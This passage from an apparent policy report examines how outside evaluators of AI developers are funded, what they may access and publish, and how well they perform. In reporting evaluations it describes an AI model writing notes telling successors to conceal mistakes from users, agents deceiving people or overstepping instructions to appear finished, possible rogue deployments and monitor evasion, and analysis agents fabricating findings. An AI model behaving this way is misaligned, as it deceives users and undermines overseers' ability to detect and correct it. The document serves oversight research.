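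The conflict of interest comes mainly from Accenture's other business. It earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could make those companies hesitate. NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release about the evaluation work mentioned this potential conflict. American regulators have been strict about similar arrangements in accounting. In 2004, a Securities and Exchange Commission judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly listed audit clients for six months because its consultants had been selling and installing software made by PeopleSoft, a company it audited.

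In Accenture's favour, it knows how businesses use AI and had the staff to start quickly. Anthropic also acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and wrote that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". That makes the arrangement easier to defend as temporary, but Anthropic did not commit to a date for ending it.

METR comes closer to the letter's terms. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face incident, according to CNBC (2026), and it is funded by donations. But it has disclosed several ties. It works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Its research centre also hosts some AI company staff, and some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Critics,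 including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Access is probably the most important of these ties. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can lose its purpose if developers stop giving it access to their models. METR has still published awkward findings. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. One of Anthropic's founders publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions, so this was only a mild test of METR's independence.

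Companies can also retaliate against employees who talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The letter's protections cover evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly.

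OpenAI also chose its own assessors, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessor's team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four credible partners but thinks the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may well have chosen good evaluators this time, but nothing prevents it from choosing more lenient ones next year.

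### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | What a bad report costs the evaluator | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Perhaps the next contract | Hopes of selling other services |
| All developers, through a levy | Nothing, if an outside body distributes the money | Developers may lobby for a small levy or lenient evaluators |
| Philanthropists | No income, but perhaps access | Donors' opinions and changing priorities |
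| The state | Nothing from the developer | Ministers may want the industry to grow |

Developers have the money to pay evaluators, and having them pay puts the cost on the companies that create the risk. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned in CNBC's report that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

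With a levy, developers still pay for evaluation, but it is harder for any one of them to punish an evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund. Someone other than the companies should decide who gets the money, because the companies might all prefer evaluators who rarely delay releases. The levy would also have to be compulsory to prevent free-riding.

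An evaluator funded by philanthropy can offend developers without losing its income, and philanthropy has so far paid for much of the independent work. The same article calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient. METR's donors have recently been generous, but an evaluator with two-year grants cannot promise to test every new model for five years.

A government institute can refuse to be hurried by a developer, but it is vulnerable to political pressure. President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he does not want to impede the industry. An evaluator whose budget depends on a government with that view may put its funding at risk by recommending that a release be stopped.

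Countries can combine these models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but it hires the inspectors itself and stations them at nuclear plants. Embedded evaluators also work on site, but the AI companies choose them. The industrial plants in Gujarat could likewise have paid into the central pool without spoiling the experiment, as long as they had no say in who received the money.

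Random assignment is harder in AI because evaluators are few and often specialise in particular risks, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn a client's accounts. Even when only two groups can do a test, picking one at random would remove the 0.6-standard-deviation bias that comes from letting the developer choose.

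### Laws and pledges

Most of the new rules require an evaluator, or specify who may be one, without changing who appoints it. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement whose commitments include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Accord may have had some influence, since ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

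Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the developer retains the auditor, it can choose and pay the auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did. The audit covers the law's duties, such as publishing a safety framework, so a developer could conceivably pass it even if no outsider had measured its model's dangers.

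California has started to regulate evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Under Fathom's model, a government licenses private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A verifier that approves everything risks losing its licence, provided that the state checks its work and is willing to withdraw the licence. False reports were common in Gujarat even though the regulator there could withdraw certificates.

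At the federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It provides for licensed verification organisations, and Fathom helped to draft the language. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports this provision. The Act was still a bill in October 2026, and Congress had not required developers to use an outside evaluator.

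Licensing would make it easier to change who appoints the evaluator. A state that keeps a list of qualified auditors could assign one to each developer and collect the fee itself. It could then have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work. The list would first need at least two auditors for each kind of test.

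## What outside evaluators of AI developers may see and publish

Even if the state appoints an AI auditor, the developer could still limit what the auditor sees and publishes. The developer could give the auditor a login only to the finished model, and the auditor would then know little more than a paying customer. Or the developer could show the auditor everything but forbid it to publish anything without permission, so even a fully independent auditor might tell the public almost nothing.

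Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such a test misses a lot. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

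Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but findings that OpenAI itself published support the argument. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol started to write notes instructing later versions of itself to conceal mistakes from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who could only question the released model might never have learned of those notes.

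### Three levels of access

In January 2026, researchers proposed a scale of three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to describe how much an outside evaluator can see. The levels combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a clean result tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers | Minimal | The evaluator found no danger by using the model much as a customer would |
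| AL2 | Grey-box: more than ordinary queries, but not full access to the internals | Substantial | Stronger attempts, aimed at likely weak points, also found nothing |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can inspect the model's internals | Comprehensive | The evaluator also looked inside the model for abilities it might be hiding |

The evaluator's level of access matters less when the evaluator finds a problem. If a model writes working attack code in reply to an ordinary query, the evaluator can tell that it has this ability without seeing its internals. But a clean result is weaker evidence when the evaluator is more likely to miss a problem. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If black-box testing finds the ability half the time, a model that passes still has about an 11% chance of having it. If deeper access lets the evaluator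 find it nine times in ten, that chance falls to about 2%.

Evaluators can better decide where to look if they know what the developer trained a model on, how the model's safeguards work and what the developer's own tests found. With this information, they can concentrate on the gaps and check the developer's claims against the records behind them.

What evaluators can see also depends on how much time they get. Some have had no access before release or less than a week, while others have had more than 20 business days. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident initially had two days on site, and six in total after later visits. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. They may have had access to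 the right records but too little time to read enough of them.

### What an audit lets a reader conclude

A second proposal from January 2026 rates the whole audit. Its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusions.

At AAL-1, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. If the company was honest, a reader can conclude that its claims about that system held up when the auditor checked them. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at more of the organisation, and so relies less on the company's word. From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor must also guard against deliberate deception. AAL-4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to mislead the auditor. According to the proposal, even the best current assessments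 of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries.

An auditor with deep access to a model can still provide little assurance about the company if the company chooses whom the auditor interviews. Suppose 30 people worked on a training run, and three of them know it went wrong. An auditor who interviews ten of the 30 at random has a 72% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the ten, it can leave out all three. The auditor can then report what the ten said, but cannot rule out that someone else would have said something different.

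### The European requirement

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its most capable models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, and must also run its own tests.

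The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through a full assessment.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

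The exemption for a failed search is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but a developer could abuse it. Evaluators need good information security to qualify, and a developer might set security requirements so strict that no evaluator could meet them. The Code also leaves how much access is adequate open to interpretation, so a developer might claim that black-box queries alone are enough for a modest risk.

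The Code has some influence on developers' paperwork. For example, it requires a public summary of how OpenAI assesses and reduces systemic risks, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as that summary. But the most detailed terms of access now come from private agreements between developers and evaluators.

### Anthropic's tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. They have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

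METR has the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

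SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Until then, readers cannot tell whether SecureBio has published all of its conclusions. Outsiders could not distinguish a developer that approved only favourable reviews for publication from one that received only favourable reviews.

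METR's terms with Anthropic are much better for readers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The two sides had to negotiate these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions.

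### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro quotes the company as saying assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources can include source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training).

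| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and length | Risks, incidents and company practices | Apollo: whether models covertly subvert their developer (four months). METR: OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: tests of alignment after training (six weeks). Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Internal material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | What OpenAI and each assessor agree is relevant |
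| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | From Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to and approves Transluce's contacts in advance |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings | Apollo can publish its own conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
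| Redactions | Only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can object publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

METR has the most freedom of the four to decide what to look for, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. METR will look for misbehaviour in that run, setting its own priorities, and can question checkpoints and read records of what the model did. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

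Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm for two days. Apollo can report the delay if it finds the alarm in the monitoring records. If the only evidence is the engineer's account, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo can then say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

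The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company control over unwritten evidence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. An employee's managers may therefore find out what Apollo is asking about.

Short engagements can also make evaluators more cautious. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then have broader access and learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. It will write its first report while still hoping for this second assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules cannot stop hopes of future access from shaping current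 findings. An evaluator with a guaranteed term of several years would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's earlier promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of this pledge. They are brief pilots, the assessors have no access to Slack (the company's internal messaging system), and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI tied the agreements to its weaker commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

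Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls METR's part extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure, according to UA.News.

When OpenAI announced the agreements, it wrote that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized" and that it was sharing its procedures to advance discussion of them. It describes the agreements as a first phase and says it plans further embedded work over the longer term.

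There are no common standards. NPR describes evaluators as working without uniform rules and at a disadvantage in their dealings with developers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, says that companies, outside evaluators and public agencies disclose different things because their roles and interests differ. The lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so narrow, since Anthropic had agreed to broader ones with METR a month earlier, also without standards. OpenAI could reasonably want to start small, especially with four organisations at once. Its plans for deeper access will be easier to believe if it sets dates for them and says what each assessor will be able to see.

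### Three dismissals

The three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, between the pledge and the agreements, were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Two of them said they were dismissed for their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI attributed the dismissals to breaches of its rules on sensitive information.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, all three see the November terms as a retreat from that promise and think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

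Outsiders can't judge which account of the dismissals is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules said. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee trying to help an evaluator can easily break a strict rule about confidential material. Either way, a developer could make its employees less afraid of talking to evaluators by listing in advance what they may say and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list.

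### Reading a redacted report

A redaction can protect a real secret or hide an embarrassing fact, and a reader usually cannot tell which. Suppose one developer in five has damaging evidence in its files, and these developers get it redacted as a trade secret 90% of the time. The other developers redact something 30% of the time, for good reasons. A report with a redaction then has about a 43% chance of concealing damaging evidence (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24)). If a report has no redactions, the chance that the developer has damaging evidence is about 3%.

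Dishonest developers therefore make people suspicious of honest ones that have real secrets to protect. Those honest developers can benefit from an evaluator who has read the full text and can say whether the missing passages matter. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

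A reader who trusts the evaluator can then worry much less about redactions, but still loses the details. When METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, it received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could publish its overall estimate, but Anthropic's redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed ones. METR's team disagreed about the question, and with less detail, outside experts are less able to judge which side was right. Six METR staff now have a desk at Anthropic, but this study was separate from their work.

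A developer can also leave information out of a document instead of redacting it later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report that had no redactions but rested substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The right to challenge redactions is less useful if a developer can avoid redactions by writing a vaguer report. Evaluators should therefore be free to say which evidence is missing from a report, as well as what was redacted.

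### Why developers set limits

The usual argument for limiting what evaluators may see and publish starts with trade secrets. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars learning how to train a model efficiently, and a rival could use that knowledge immediately. But the same information can bear on how risky a model is, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. For instance, competitors would value knowing how a company rewards its model during training, and an evaluator would examine this first to find out why the model lies.

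Evaluators often work for several developers. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR staff at Anthropic are bound by confidentiality agreements and work apart from their colleagues. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

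This separation makes it harder to compare the two companies. Someone who had seen both companies' training methods would be best placed to judge which was more careful, but the rules exist partly to prevent anyone from having that knowledge. METR could still examine the same questions at both companies and publish the answers side by side, if both allowed it.

Developers can more easily justify withholding customer data and legal advice. A customer who uploads medical records has not agreed to let an outside evaluator read them. But an evaluator needs to see some real use to learn how a model behaves in practice, so a developer might share a sample of conversations with the names removed or ask customers for permission.

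Each outsider with access is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and they later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. If METR's systems had held an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a more successful attack could have let criminals or a foreign government run that model without safeguards. Deeper access also creates opportunities to tamper with a model or work out how the developer built it.

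These risks are a better reason to control where evaluators work than to withhold information from them. If evaluators use the developer's hardware in the developer's offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, the material never has to leave the company's systems, and evaluators can study a model's internals without taking away a copy. But this makes them more dependent on the developer, which could watch what they look at and cut off their access at any time.

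Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners keep a great deal confidential, but they work for a regulator with legal powers. A bank can't refuse to show them its books, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to rely mainly on publication. Restrictions on publishing therefore matter more for an AI evaluator than for a bank examiner. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all.

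### Checking one claim at a time

An evaluator could work inside a company with full access to its systems and still report little more than that its staff spent four months there and saw nothing alarming. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. Access gives an evaluator the chance to find evidence, but a reader also needs to know what the evaluator was trying to find out and what would have changed its mind.

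Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims a developer has made. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about scheming that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Apollo will assess versions of all four at OpenAI.

| Claim | What an evaluator could examine |
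|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer | Training code, data and rewards, to see whether the model ever gained by deceiving |
| Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour | The developer's tests, and new ones that the evaluator designs |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | Records of what the model did inside the company |
| Someone would detect the model's reasoning if it planned subversion | Whether monitors catch planted examples of such reasoning |

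An evaluator can test some claims more fully than others. A single genuine attempt in the records disproves the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but no sample can prove it. Suppose the company has a million records, and the evaluator reads 3,000 chosen at random without finding an attempt. By the same calculation that applies to planted cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one record in a thousand contains an attempt, which means up to about 1,000 records still could. An honest report would give this figure rather than simply state that the evaluator had confirmed the claim.

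The figure also depends on the claim about detection, because it holds only if the evaluator would recognise an attempt. If the model can plan subversion without showing it in its written reasoning, clean records are much less reassuring. An evaluator should probably test detection before spending weeks reading records.

In its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR assessed whether the report explained its evidence for each major claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it overall. Unlike a single verdict on the whole report, these separate assessments let readers see when a claim is probably true but badly argued, or well argued from evidence that nobody outside the company can check.

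A weakness of checking claims is that the developer usually decides what to claim. If a company has never said how quickly it responds to alarms, the evaluator has no claim about response times to check. The developer can also make a claim so vague that almost nothing would disprove it, such as that it takes "appropriate" care. Apollo avoids part of this problem by listing the four claims that every developer ought to make. Evaluators also need some time to look for problems that nobody has thought to make claims about, as METR will do within OpenAI's largest training run.

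## How far AI developers could rely on outside evaluators' results

In 2024, a widely read blog post argued that AI developers were hardly using outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since then. The author knew of only one developer, Google DeepMind, that had recently shared a model with a specialist evaluator before release, and thought it had shared very little. Developers also invited outside experts to attack their models, but typically for about ten hours each, whereas a specialist team might spend 10,000 hours building its tests.

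Outside testing has grown a great deal since then. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve model evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers. One dates from March 2023 and the other eleven from August 2024 to September 2026. All covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR has also started reviewing developers' own arguments about risk, and in 2026 it assessed four companies at once.

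The case for letting outside evaluators replace a developer's own tests depends on four premises: the evaluator is competent, it has enough time and staff, its methods measure what matters, and its findings change what the developer does. If each premise held in 80% of evaluations, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%.

METR is a good test case for the premises because it has published a lot about how it works. It has also had unusually deep access and generous donors, so smaller evaluators will probably find the same work harder.

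### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), dealt with sabotage, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for the models Anthropic had in use. Anthropic published it with a review by its own staff and one by METR.

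METR reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it worked on the review for about ten weeks. Anthropic shared the full risk report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One assumption concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to hide what it intends.

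Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning about them. The model might also recognise tests without writing that it had, which would make Anthropic's tests less reassuring.

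METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it was much more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

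METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. This evidence was reassuring in May, but much of it would not have been available to someone deciding whether to release the model.

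| Review | Risk | METR agreed that | METR objected that |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The risk was low | The model might hide bad aims, or recognise tests, without writing any reasoning |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | The risk was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's July 2026 models automating research | The risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

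All three verdicts supported Anthropic's main conclusion, but a reviewer who approved everything would have reached the same ones, so the mistakes METR found are better evidence of its competence than its agreement is. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks inside the company, according to METR's *Updates*.

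METR's competence at protecting information is less certain. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR overlooked this partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill. An independent security researcher also told METR that it had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible to outsiders. It has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. A developer that hands over an unreleased model needs an evaluator that is good at protecting information as well as testing.

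The reviews also depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. In 2025 METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether theirs matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, which would have been unlikely to expose a developer that had set out to deceive METR. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

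### An assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

- **Means:** whether agents were capable of it. METR used four of its own benchmarks and two others, gave agents eight open-ended challenges and collected information on how the companies used them.
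- **Motive:** whether agents might try. METR collected incidents from public reports, from the companies and from its own tests.
- **Opportunity:** whether safeguards would stop them. METR asked the companies about their monitoring and studied how far an agent's written reasoning revealed what it was doing.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish them or appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially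 more plausible within months.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but it acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. If six companies joined such an assessment and two left when they saw that the findings would embarrass them, the published report could be accurate about the remaining four and still give readers too favourable a picture of the industry.

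METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this had affected the pilot's design and some of its judgement calls. These compromises affected the public more than the companies. Each company received a private report, so a developer that relied on METR for its own decisions could learn more than a reader of the public version.

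### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident tested whether an evaluator could handle a large amount of evidence at short notice. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI and published their findings four weeks after they first arrived. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had to work through more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought.

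Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A transcript of 2 million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which takes about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working ten-hour days for six days would have 180 hours in total, not enough to read two such transcripts. Reading 1,300 of them would take 65 people a year.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis for the outside evaluators and wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, so they may have made those agents' misconduct sound milder than it was.

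GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied about the incident, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. A model from another company could have checked some of the agents' work, though OpenAI might have objected to showing its records to a competitor's system.

The investigators still achieved a lot in the time they had. When METR told OpenAI that the data it had received were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a fuller set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. METR thought that AI had helped it understand the incident much faster, and that a similar investigation without AI would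 have been infeasible in the time.

### Too little time and too few people

Evaluators also have too little time for ordinary tests before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, according to NPR, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. A standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expects the problem to get worse.

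In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, several testers complained about limited time and access. Some now have days to test a model when they used to have weeks. Researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reach its usage limit.

Developers could fix some of this themselves by giving outside evaluators more time. A developer with its own test results loses little by giving an outsider only four days. Without those results, it would have a strong reason to wait for the outsider's, so today's short deadlines may partly reflect how little developers rely on outside work. But waiting 20 business days for every model would slow releases, and evaluators would need enough staff to test several models at once.

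METR does not seem to be short of money. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits, which is less than 1% of that amount. Other evaluators may find costs harder to meet. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered building a harder test of hacking ability using unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with twenty could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

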